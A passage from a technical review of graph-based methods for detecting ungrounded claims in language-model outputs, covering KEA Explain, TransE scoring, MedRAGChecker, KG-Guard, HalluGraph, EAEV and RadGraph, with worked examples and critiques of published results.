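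The Spearman correlation between predicted precision and human ratings was 0.68 in English, 0.63 in Russian, 0.60 in Welsh and 0.38 in Maltese. These figures come from 50 texts per language, which Soto Martinez and colleagues chose to spread the model's own scores evenly. A random sample of outputs, most of them probably good, would give lower correlations.

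## Comparing whole graphs with embeddings and kernels: KEA Explain

Comparing a graph of the output with a graph of the source raises the problem of paraphrase again. Exact matching treats "acquired" in output (a) and "bought" in the source as different relations.

One remedy is to compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of phrases. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A program can accept "acquired" as a match for "bought" if their similarity is high enough. But "Halden Group" and "Bergen Group" may also have similar embeddings, since they share a word and both look like company names.

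### How KEA Explain works

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, use embeddings to align the labels in two graphs and then compare the graphs as wholes. The check has six steps:

1. A language model extracts triples from the output and the source. If there is no source, the program looks up the output's entities in Wikidata and builds the second graph from the facts and descriptions it finds there and in Wikipedia.
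2. For each output triple, the program keeps the source triple with the most similar embedding. It ignores the rest of the source graph when computing the score.
3. It embeds every entity and relation label and merges the closest labels into clusters, stopping at an average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.35. Labels in the same cluster count as identical, so "Paris" and "capital of France" become interchangeable.
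4. A Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a measure of how much structure two graphs share, gives a score between 0 and 1.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the program flags the output.
6. To explain a flag, the program looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). It lists the edges to add and delete, and GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a paragraph.

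The model in step 1 receives both texts in one prompt, with an instruction to use the same labels for similar concepts in both graphs. This helps with paraphrase, but it could also remove an error before the comparison starts. In step 6, the program would find no contradictory pair to explain for output (c), because the swapped triple shares only its relation with the correct one.

### One round of relabelling

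The kernel first counts the labels that two graphs have in common. It then gives every node a new label made from its old one and those of its neighbours, and counts again. In Haskins and Adams's worked example, relations are nodes too, so a single triple makes a three-node graph. Here is one round for output (b), leaving out the date:

| Node | New label, source | New label, output | Match before | Match after |
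|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Halden Group + {bought} | Bergen Group + {bought} | no | no |
| Relation | bought + {Halden Group, Norvik Systems} | bought + {Bergen Group, Norvik Systems} | yes | no |
| Company sold | Norvik Systems + {bought} | Norvik Systems + {bought} | yes | yes |

The graphs have two matches before the round and one after it, 3 in total. Comparing either graph with itself gives 3 + 3 = 6, so the normalised score is 3/√(6 × 6) = 0.5. In the second round the mismatch reaches Norvik Systems, and no matches remain. KEA Explain runs five rounds, which lowers the score to 3/18, or 0.17.

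This calculation lets labels spread both ways along an edge. A kernel can also follow the arrows, so that each node takes in only the labels it points to. The published example is compatible with both versions, but they give very different results on the Norvik outputs:

| Output, reduced to one triple | Grounded? | Both ways | Along the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), "acquired" and "bought" in one cluster | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
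| (a), "acquired" and "bought" in separate clusters | yes | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| (b), the two buyers in separate clusters | no | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| (b), the two buyers in one cluster | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (c), roles swapped | no | 1.00 | 0.17 |

In both versions, a paraphrase that the clustering misses scores lower than the wrong buyer. No threshold on the final score can correct that, so the check depends on the clustering being right. A stricter clustering cutoff would keep the buyers apart but miss more paraphrases, and a looser one would do the opposite. In *Attention-Augmented Knowledge Graph Alignment for Evaluating LLM Factual Consistency*, Gunapala, Mamta and colleagues also argue that the clustering is sensitive to its threshold and can merge labels with different meanings. They instead propose aligning labels by their neighbours in the graph, but give no figures.

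The kernel score also poorly reflects how many errors an output contains. If a text states ten facts about one person and labels spread in both directions, one wrong object lowers the score from 1 to 0.52, because the mismatch passes through the person's node to all the other facts. A second wrong object lowers it only to 0.48.

One way to ease the conflict is to use embeddings only to find similar source triples and an entailment model to make the final judgment, as Agrawal did. A tolerant search does no harm if the entailment model detects that the buyer is wrong. Failed extractions probably account for part of Agrawal's poor result, so it is weak evidence against the idea itself. Where a wrong name is unacceptable, as in law, a check can match names exactly, although this produces more false alarms.

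### Results with and without a source

Haskins and Adams tested their system on two of GraphEval's datasets, SummEval and QAGS-C, where the source is a news article. To test it without a source, they used the 238 GPT-3 biographies on which Rashad and colleagues had tested FactAlign. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Compared with | Threshold | Checker precision | Checker recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
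|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | article | 0.15 | 28% | 74% | 21% | 76.1% |
| QAGS-C | article | 0.50 | 49% | 66% | 23% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3 biographies | Wikidata and Wikipedia | 0.30 | 73% | 98% | 94% | 52.3% |

On SummEval, only GraphEval with the TrueTeacher model scored higher than KEA Explain, at 79.2%. On QAGS-C, KEA Explain came fifth of seven, behind all three versions of GraphEval and behind TrueTeacher applied to whole summaries. Averaged over both datasets, TrueTeacher on its own scored 75.3% and KEA Explain 73.6%, so comparing graphs was no more accurate than using a good entailment model.

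Even this comparison probably overstates KEA Explain's performance, because Haskins and Adams chose the threshold for each benchmark to maximise balanced accuracy on that benchmark. The wrong-buyer example, which scored 0.17, would pass at the SummEval threshold and fail at the QAGS-C one. AUROC, which needs no threshold, was 0.79 on SummEval and 0.70 on QAGS-C. The labels may differ as well. The published scores imply that about 10% of the SummEval summaries and 26% of the QAGS-C summaries were ungrounded, which doesn't match the label proportions the paper lists.

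KEA Explain did much worse on the biographies. Haskins and Adams report an F1 of 0.841, which they describe as similar to SelfCheckGPT's and AlignScore's, but flagging every sentence would score 0.844. KEA Explain flagged nearly all the accurate sentences too. Haskins and Adams suspect that Wikidata lacks many of the obscure people and facts in the biographies, so a correct sentence often has nothing to match.

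The explanations are the more promising part. One corrected a summary's claim that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck, when he had broken his wrist. In a sample of 20 faulty summaries, the explanations' average rating was 4.85 out of 5 for the most serious errors and 3.15 for the mildest. Subtle errors leave fewer contradictory triples to build an explanation from.

### TransE: scoring a triple by distance

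KEA Explain takes its embeddings from a model trained on text. Another kind comes from a knowledge graph. TransE, from 2013, gives every entity and relation a vector and trains them so that the subject's vector h plus the relation's vector r lands near the object's vector t:

distance = ‖h + r − t‖

A short distance means the triple fits the graph. Real systems use many dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Norvik Systems is at (1, 2) and the relation "founded in" is (3, −1), so h + r = (4, 1).

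| Object | Vector t | Distance from (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (4.1, 1.0) | 0.10 |
| Bergen | (4.2, 1.1) | 0.22 |
| Halden Group | (1.5, 2.5) | 2.92 |

The score easily rules out a company as the place of foundation, but Bergen scores almost as well as Oslo. Both are Norwegian cities that take part in many of the same relations, so they have similar vectors.

Swapped roles are easier to detect. Adding the relation vector to Oslo's vector gives (7.1, 0), which is 6.4 away from Norvik Systems. But TransE does badly with relations that hold in both directions, since h + r = t and t + r = h can both be true only if r is zero.

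Training needs both true and false triples, and the false ones are usually made by corrupting true ones. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (2020) gives the example of turning (New York City, country, United States) into (United States, country, New York City). More plausible corruptions should teach the model finer distinctions, but *HaSa* (2023) found that these are more often true facts missing from the graph, in which case training pushes the vectors of a true fact apart.

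### Plausible, true and supported

*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) examines how well such scores can recognise a wrong entity of the right type. It tested TransE and four other embedding methods on facts from Wikidata. In the easy version of the test, each false triple had a random entity as its object. In the hard version, the false object had the same type as the true one and was among a model's top ten predictions, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that the triple was false. Examples from the hard version include (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO).

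TransE's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 82.9% on the small dataset and from 98.6% to 79.7% on the medium one, and the other methods fell by similar amounts. Plausible wrong entities therefore cause many more mistakes, although the scores remain much better than guessing. The hard version is close to a worst case because its false triples came from the models' own mistakes.

A more basic problem is that even a perfect score of this kind would measure whether a triple fits a large graph, while a grounding check tests whether it follows from one source. A true fact would pass even if the source never mentions it, and a correctly reported fact could fail because it is surprising or too recent for the graph. Norvik Systems and Marta Keller would probably have no vectors. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) adds that close agreement between vectors does not even establish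 that the final answer is factual.

Some systems use the scores within these limits. *OMNIA* (2026) uses TransE only to discard unlikely triples before a language model evaluates the rest. *LEC-KG* (2026) uses RotatE, a related method that treats relations as rotations, but also stores the passage of text behind each extracted triple, so that support can be tested separately from plausibility.

### Checking medical answers against a graph

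Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combined TransE with entailment to check medical answers. A language model splits each answer into triples, and an entailment model compares each triple with the retrieved passages. The program also looks for the triple's entities in DRKG, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases with about 5.8 million edges, and turns the TransE distance into a score:

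p = σ(−‖h + r − t‖), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Even a perfect match scores only 0.5 under this formula. In the example above, Oslo would score 0.48, Bergen 0.44 and Halden Group 0.05. The program blends this score with a measure of how well the names match, then combines the result with the entailment probability.

To limit false alarms, Ji and colleagues designed a rule that uses the graph only when its score is below 0.3 and the entailment probability is above 0.7. They could not use the rule with DRKG because most of its scores were below 0.3. The formula probably contributes, since any distance above 0.85 gives a p below 0.3.

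The main example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The entailment model gives it 0.93, the graph gives it 0.05, and the combined score is 0.18. Rejecting this claim could protect a child from Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. But if the retrieved passages support the claim, it is grounded even though it is false, and the graph score is checking truth instead of grounding.

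Adding DRKG raised the share of claims labelled as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3% for one answering model but lowered it from 20.7% to 10.4% for another. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to gaps in the graph, which covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims. BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2% and did better on average. However, the BioPortal version looks up relations directly instead of using TransE, so coverage may not be the only reason it did better.

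The graph was most useful for drugs. When it changed the verdict on a claim about a drug's side effects, the change was right in 72% of 47 cases. For links between genes and diseases, it was right in only 51% of 31 cases, which Ji and colleagues attribute to noisier TransE vectors. They also report that, on claims where the BioPortal version and entailment alone disagreed, human annotators agreed with the BioPortal version 69.8% of the time and with entailment alone 63.4%. If the two methods give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, an annotator can agree with only one of them, so the shares can't total more than 100% and the figures must describe some other set of claims.

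### Answers drawn from a knowledge base

When a language model answers a question from a knowledge base, the source is already a graph. A program retrieves the part of the graph around the entities in the question, and the model picks its answer from that part. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the answers of three such systems by hand and found that about 30% of the answers contained hallucinations.

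One question asked for a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The retrieved triples identified MarketMakers as the answer, but the model answered Dealmakers Expo, another event with the same sponsor, because its name sounded plausible. Both names are in the graph, so name matching would miss the error.

Their detector, LUCID, records how much attention the model gave each node and edge while writing the answer, and how closely each relation resembles the question. A graph neural network then estimates the probability of a hallucination. Such a network works much like Weisfeiler-Lehman relabelling, except that it passes vectors between neighbours and learns how to combine them. LUCID outperformed 15 other methods, including an entailment-based version of SelfCheckGPT with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75. It needs the model's internal attention scores, which providers of closed models don't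 usually share.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) avoids that requirement. Its detector marks the entities from the question and the proposed answers in the retrieved graph, adds a node for the question, and uses a graph network to classify each answer. The table gives F1 for detecting wrong answers on three benchmarks. WebQSP contains real search queries, CWQ has more complex questions built from templates, and PUGG is in Polish.

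| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the triples as text | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |

KG-Guard's lead is clear only on WebQSP. On CWQ and PUGG, more than 70% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer already gives a high F1. The area under the precision-recall curve shows more of a difference. KG-Guard reached 94.2 on CWQ and 90.0 on PUGG, while a detector with no information would get about 72 on each. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest judge available in late 2026, and it ranked first when the researchers switched to another question-answering system.

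Having the language model revise the flagged answers raised the answers' F1 by 13.0 to 14.5 points, mostly in the first round.

The labels behind these results measure correctness, so an answer counts as hallucinated if it isn't on the benchmark's list of correct answers, even when the retrieved graph supports it. LUCID's definition of hallucination covers conflicts with the facts as well as with the retrieved triples. KG-Guard also needs labelled examples from the system it will check, and Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new detector for each combination of language model, retrieval method and question-answering system.

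## Entity and relation checks on answers from retrieved documents: HalluGraph and EAEV

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer from them. The source is again ordinary text, often from several documents. Law is a common use, and mistakes there can be expensive. *HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which commercial legal RAG tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The paper's check, also called HalluGraph, combines name matching with triple matching.

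### How HalluGraph scores an answer

HalluGraph builds one graph each for the passages, the question and the answer. A spaCy recogniser with legal extensions marks people, organisations, dates and legal provisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then extracts triples in free wording, as in OpenIE. Two scores compare the graphs:

- Entity grounding (EG) is the share of the answer's entities that also occur in the passages or the question, with the same type and the same normalised text.
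- Relation preservation (RP) is the share of the answer's relations that also occur there, between the same entities and with a "compatible" label. The paper does not define "compatible".

A weighted sum combines them:

combined score = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

Noël and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, and it was usually about 0.7. If the answer contains no relations, RP is undefined and the program leaves it out. EG is close to precision-source with whole-name matching, except that names in the question also count as supported.

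The table gives scores for the six Norvik outputs with α at 0.7, assuming perfect extraction and at most one relation per output.

| Output | Grounded? | EG | RP | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) if "acquired" counts as compatible with "bought" | yes | 3/3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (a) if it does not | yes | 3/3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| (b) another buyer | no | 2/3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| (c) roles swapped | no | 3/3 | 0 | 0.70 |
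| (d) 14 million for 40 million | no | 1/2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| (e) "not" dropped | no | 1/1 | none | 1.00 |
| (f) "eight years after" | yes | 1/2 | 0 | 0.35 |

Swapping the buyer and the company lowers the score by 0.3, the same amount as a paraphrase that the relation check does not match. Output (e) gets a perfect score because "chief executive" is not a named entity, so there is no relation to check.

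### Tests on leases and court opinions

Noël and colleagues generated 550 question-and-answer pairs from 25 commercial leases and another 550 from 25 appellate court opinions. They made ungrounded versions of the answers by replacing names (for example, "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc.") or inserting contradictions, such as inconsistent calculations. The table gives AUROC for these sets and for two control topics.

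| Test set | BERTScore | NLI model | HalluGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Court opinions | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Economics (control) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Coral biology (control) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

On leases, HalluGraph leads the NLI model by only 0.02, and this lead is less certain than it would be if the 550 pairs were independent, because many of the questions concern the same lease. HalluGraph's lead on court opinions is large, but the NLI model is BART-MNLI, a general-purpose model trained on sentence pairs. Noël and colleagues do not say whether they split the documents before giving them to it.

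Stronger entailment checkers might have closed much of the gap. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) compared several on RAGTruth, a collection of language-model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations. AUROC for single sentences was 0.72 for a plain NLI model, 0.83 for MiniCheck and 0.85 for a 14-billion-parameter language model acting as judge.

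The way Noël and colleagues constructed the errors also favours HalluGraph. If the replacement name appears nowhere in the lease, EG can catch it with only a correct list of names. EG alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 and RP alone reached 0.65, while the two together reached 0.89. Nearly all the performance therefore comes from matching names, dates and amounts. On a test set containing only swapped roles, EG would be no better than chance.

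*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how much artificial errors can make a detector look better than it is. One of Sinha's detectors averages scores for embedding similarity, entailment according to the same BART model, and similarity between individual words. Sinha set the threshold separately for each dataset so that the detector would flag about 95% of the hallucinated answers.

| Dataset | Where the errors came from | Hallucinated answers flagged | False-alarm rate |
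|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | answers by six language models | 95% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |

BART-MNLI alone also flagged every correct answer in HaluEval when the threshold was set to catch 95% of errors. Such a threshold can cause many false alarms when the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap. But performance also looks poor on AUROC, which covers all thresholds. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the published means and standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.56 on HaluEval, where 0.5 is chance.

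GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the HaluEval errors with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector would have had a false-alarm rate of about 78% when catching the same share. ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval errors on request, so RAGTruth is the better guide to errors that models make unprompted.

Noël and colleagues did not test HalluGraph on errors that a model made unprompted. On such errors, HalluGraph would probably keep its advantage over BART-MNLI when the model gets a name wrong. But in the small study by Hagar and colleagues, most hallucinations involved no invented names or numbers.

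### What an embedded graph guarantees

Noël and colleagues also give a formal guarantee that EG and RP both equal 1 if the answer's graph fits inside the combined graph of the passages and the question, with every label preserved. They conclude that such an answer is "provably grounded".

The proposition is false as written, because the paper defines the labels as entity and relation types, without the names. For example, "Bergen Group bought Norvik Systems" has the form organisation, bought, organisation, so it maps onto the source triple about Halden Group, but its EG is 1/2. Including the names in the labels makes the proposition true, and it then follows almost directly from the definitions of the two scores.

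Even the repaired version guarantees only the scores, not the accuracy of the extraction. As in GraphEval, extraction can drop a condition or a "not". If a lease lets the tenant leave early only with the landlord's written consent, and extraction drops that condition, an answer that omits it could pass. Noël and colleagues chose free-wording extraction partly to capture phrases like "subject to prior written consent", but the guarantee still depends on the extractor capturing them.

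Counting the question as part of the source can also let false premises go undetected. If a user asks why Bergen Group bought Norvik Systems when it did not, an answer that repeats the error can score 1 on both measures, because the names and the relation all occur in the question.

Noël and colleagues recommend EG as a strict check on citations. For "Smith v. Jones, 500 U.S. 123 (1995)", it would look for the parties, the reporter citation and the year in the retrieved documents. The judge in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in conversations, first decides whether a cited legal authority exists and matches the citation details, then whether it fully supports what the answer attributes to it. HalluGraph relies on RP, the much weaker of its two scores, to detect when an answer cites a case correctly but misstates the ruling.

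### Text length and the number of entities

HalluGraph failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Test set | Average words | Average entities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 85 | 6.2 | 0.42 |
| Leases | 520 | 24.1 | 0.94 |
| Court opinions | 650 | 32.5 | 0.84 |

Noël and colleagues attribute the failure to empty or nearly empty graphs, which more than 70% of the TruthfulQA cases produced. Empty graphs would explain a score near 0.5, since the answers would tie, but not a lower one. The score may have fallen below 0.5 because false answers repeated the question's names more often than true ones did. TruthfulQA is also designed to test truth, and the paper does not specify what text served as the source.

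Performance on the control topics rose with length, which supports the idea that HalluGraph needs a fairly long text. But length and entity count don't fully explain performance, because court opinions have more of both than leases but a lower AUROC. Complicated wording also matters. AUROC fell to 0.85 on a subset of contracts with convoluted clauses because the extractor missed entities, which lowered the scores of correct answers.

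A wrong name is also more likely to match when the source contains many names. If a search returns three leases and the answer gives the rent from the wrong one, every name and amount in the answer still appears in the retrieved passages. The published description of the test errors does not include this kind of mix-up, though it is an obvious risk when a system retrieves several similar documents.

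Coverage is a problem for outside graphs too. The drug graph DRKG, which Ji and colleagues used to check medical answers, covered 78% of the claims in a set of consumer questions about drugs and similar topics, but only 45% in a set based on research abstracts. DRKG fell furthest behind BioPortal on the set where its coverage was lowest.

### Graphs that include verbs and roles

A graph can include much more than names. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, 2026) uses abstract meaning representation, which turns each sentence into a graph of concepts and their roles. Verbs are nodes and negation has its own mark, so the graph of output (e) would differ from that of the source.

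Their program links similar nodes in the source and the answer, then weights the links with a maximum-flow algorithm, which calculates how much can pass through a network of channels with limited capacity. A graph neural network then classifies the whole structure as supported or unsupported.

The network's F1 for hallucinated answers was 94.8% on HaluEval and 89.2% on MedHallu, a medical dataset where GPT-4o had scored 87.7%. F1 fell when Landes and colleagues removed links, and fell less when they moved them, so the network uses the alignment. But the comparison with GPT-4o is uneven, because they trained a separate network on each dataset and took the language models' scores from earlier publications. They did not compare the network with an entailment classifier. A network trained on deliberately written errors could also learn to recognise how such answers are written.

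On HDM-Bench, F1 was 85.0%, 11 points above the best earlier system. But 76% of the examples there are hallucinated, so labeling every example hallucinated would give an F1 of 86.4%.

### How EAEV matches each mention

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method called EAEV that checks names, numbers and other noun phrases one at a time. For each mention in the answer, a search selects up to five short windows of text from the passages and chooses the most relevant as evidence. The program then computes three scores:

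- **Identity** is 1 if the window contains the mention word for word, and otherwise depends on how many words they share.
- **Meaning** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the mention and the window.
- **Numbers** is the count of numbers found in both, divided by the count of different numbers found in either.

The support for the mention is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for names and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for numerical mentions. A window that contains key terms from the question gets a bonus. If simple pattern rules detect a contradiction, such as conflicting dates, 1 is subtracted from the support.

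The example below uses the Norvik sentence "Halden Group bought the company from her in 2019 for 40 million euros" as the window. It sets meaning to 0.50 throughout, omits the bonus and the contradiction rules, and calculates shared words with the usual formula for the "token set ratio", the measure EAEV uses.

| Mention | Correct? | Identity | Meaning | Numbers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
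| Halden Group | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Bergen Group | no | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 40 million euros | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 14 million euros | no | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |

The wrong price scores 0.90 on identity because it shares "million" and "euros" with the window, so the numbers score has to distinguish it from the right price. The right price gets only half of the full numbers score because the window also contains 2019. In (c), where the roles are swapped, every name gets the same support as in a correct sentence, so only a pattern rule could catch the error at this stage.

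EAEV then tests whether the support is stable by recalculating it after each of four changes and keeping the lowest result. Three affect only formatting: removing capitals and punctuation, compressing spaces, and keeping only letters and digits. The fourth removes the strongest evidence window. Jia and colleagues call this a counterfactual analysis, although none of the changes alters a fact.

Removing the best window penalises facts that the passages state only once. The Norvik source gives the price in a single sentence, so even the correct price would lose its support. Still, the stability test contributed more than any other component: without it, mean AUROC on the largest model fell from 87.55 to 82.03, compared with 83.60 without the numbers score, 84.07 without the meaning score and 85.12 without the identity score. The paper does not report the four changes separately. Retrieved passages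 often overlap, so repetition across them may be a useful sign of support.

Jia and colleagues used these scores to put tags around weakly supported mentions, then fine-tuned a language model to take the question, passages and answer and reproduce the answer with the tags in place. Mentions with weak or unstable support carry more weight in training. The published results come from this fine-tuned model, which is the final detector. Because it can learn from the passages directly, the results do not show how accurate the matching scores are by themselves.

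### EAEV's results

Jia and colleagues tested EAEV on RAGTruth, HotpotQA and DelucionQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining information from different Wikipedia articles, and DelucionQA is based on car manuals. The best competing method on average was TSV, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal states to separate true answers from false ones. The table gives AUROC for whole answers, in percent.

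| Language model | Method | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TSV | 79.34 | 82.07 | 85.87 | 82.43 |
| | EAEV | 81.73 | 86.74 | 85.68 | 84.72 |
| LLaMA2-7B | TSV | 78.87 | 75.04 | 77.21 | 77.04 |
| | EAEV | 82.12 | 77.91 | 78.87 | 79.63 |
| LLaMA2-13B | TSV | 84.55 | 83.12 | 84.96 | 84.21 |
| | EAEV | 87.89 | 88.12 | 86.65 | 87.55 |

EAEV scored lower only on DelucionQA with Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.19 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, but the paper gives no measure of spread, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

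The eleven methods compared with EAEV include RefChecker, which tests triples, and RAGAS, which uses a language model to check separate statements. Most of the others rely on a model's internal signals or repeated samples. None is a dedicated entailment classifier such as AlignScore or MiniCheck, so the results do not show whether matching mentions is better than checking entailment. Bouke's figures for RAGTruth can't provide that comparison, because they are for sentences and EAEV's main results are for whole answers. When Jia and colleagues scored single entities on RAGTruth, EAEV's AUROC was between 77 and 78.

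They also tried a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and report a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 81.6% and an F1 of 75.4%. The paper defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. The three figures must use different kinds of averaging or contain an error.

Tagging entities can catch a wrong answer but misplace the error, as a published example shows. The passages give Masherbrum's height as 7,821 metres and Khunyang Chhish's as 7,823 metres, but the answer calls Masherbrum the taller mountain. EAEV rightly flags the answer, but it tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported even though the passages contain that height. The error is in the comparison, so a reader who followed the tags would check a correct number.

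In a test on 50 answers, EAEV took about 37 seconds per answer, compared with 267 seconds for SelfCheckGPT, which has to generate several more answers for each one it checks.

### Does the answering model matter?

In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) examined whether a graph check works equally well on answers from different language models. The graph's nodes are the question, the retrieved passages and the answer's sentences, and the program links two nodes if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4. The graph contains no names or extracted relations. An answer scores high if its sentences have many links to passages and, through them, to the question.

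The data were 5,767 answers from RAGTruth. The last column below shows how much higher grounded answers scored than hallucinated ones in the test portion, so a useful check should have a positive value.

| Answering model | Answers with hallucinations | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.016 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.029 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | +0.007 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.010 |
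| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.008 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.038 |

Shen concludes that the Llama-2 models' hallucinations tend to drift away from the passages, while those of the GPT models and Mistral stay close to the passages' wording. In one example, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a laptop keyboard, but the answer got a perfect score because it otherwise resembled the passages. Shen recommends NLI for such cases.

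The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a split between model families is weak. The gaps are tiny, and at the overall hallucination rates the test set would contain only about 6 hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5. The pattern also depends on the similarity threshold, since the gap is positive for all six models at 0.6 and above.

AUROC for the whole test set was 0.556. It rose to 0.669 when Shen reversed the scores for the GPT and Mistral answers, but within the two groups it was only 0.524 and 0.509. Most of the rise probably comes from separating the GPT and Mistral answers from the Llama-2 answers, since the Llama-2 models hallucinated more often. At the published rates, a score based only on which group wrote the answer would reach about 0.64.

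Sinha found no similar split between models on 300 RAGTruth examples. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of hallucinations, the false-alarm rate was 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama-2 and 88% for Mistral. The safer conclusion from both studies is that similarity to the passages is a poor sign of grounding, whichever of these models wrote the answer.

### When entity matching wins

Entity matching is most useful when an answer consists largely of exact items, such as parties, dates, amounts and citations, and the source writes each of them in only one way. It can then catch a substituted name that a weak NLI model misses, and a reviewer can see which item to look for. It works well for answers about a single long contract, but not for short answers with few names or for questions where the likely mistake is a lost condition, a reversed obligation or a fact taken from the wrong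 document.

No published work compares HalluGraph or EAEV with a strong entailment checker, or tests whether name matching improves one. The nearest evidence concerns another signal that takes little compute, the drop in a sentence's probability when the retrieved passages are removed from a language model's input. Bouke found that adding this signal raised the AUROC of weaker checkers on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07, but did not improve the 14-billion-parameter judge or MiniCheck with the full context.

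## Radiology reports: graph matching judged against radiologists

In radiology, researchers have run graph matching and language-model judges on the same texts and compared the results with specialists' error counts. The systems being tested draft reports from X-rays or CT scans. Text metrics can't process these images, so they compare each draft with a reference text, the radiologist's report on the same image. Anything the draft mentions that is visible in the image but missing from the radiologist's report therefore counts as an error.

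### The RadGraph schema

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, designed a fixed schema for chest X-ray reports with two kinds of entity. Anatomy entities are body parts, such as "lung". Observations are things seen or diagnosed, such as "effusion", and each has one of three labels: definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the entities:

| Relation | Runs from | Runs to | Example |
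|---|---|---|---|
| Located at | observation | anatomy | effusion → pleural |
| Modify | observation or anatomy | the same kind | small → effusion |
| Suggestive of | observation | observation | opacity → pneumonia |

These types prevent some swapped roles. For example, the schema allows an effusion to be located at a lung, but not the reverse.

Radiologists labelled 500 reports from a Boston hospital, and the researchers trained an extractor on about 425 of them. Two radiologists then independently labelled 100 more reports for testing, half from Boston and half from Stanford. The table gives F1 for the extractor and for one radiologist measured against the other.

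| | Extractor, Boston | Radiologist, Boston | Extractor, Stanford | Radiologist, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Observation, present | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Observation, uncertain | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Observation, absent | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Relations | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The extractor recognises absent findings about as reliably as body parts, but uncertain findings much less reliably. Relations are harder to extract than entities, and even the radiologists often disagreed about them on the Stanford reports.

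### "No pneumothorax" under RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 compares the graphs of two reports. As the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, two entities match if they have the same text and the same label, and two relations match if they have the same type and connect the same entities. The score is the average of two F1 values:

RadGraph F1 = ½ × (F1 for entities + F1 for relations)

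Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax", meaning that there is a little fluid around the left lung but no air has leaked into the same space. The graph's five entities are "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax", the last labelled absent. Its three relations are that "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural".

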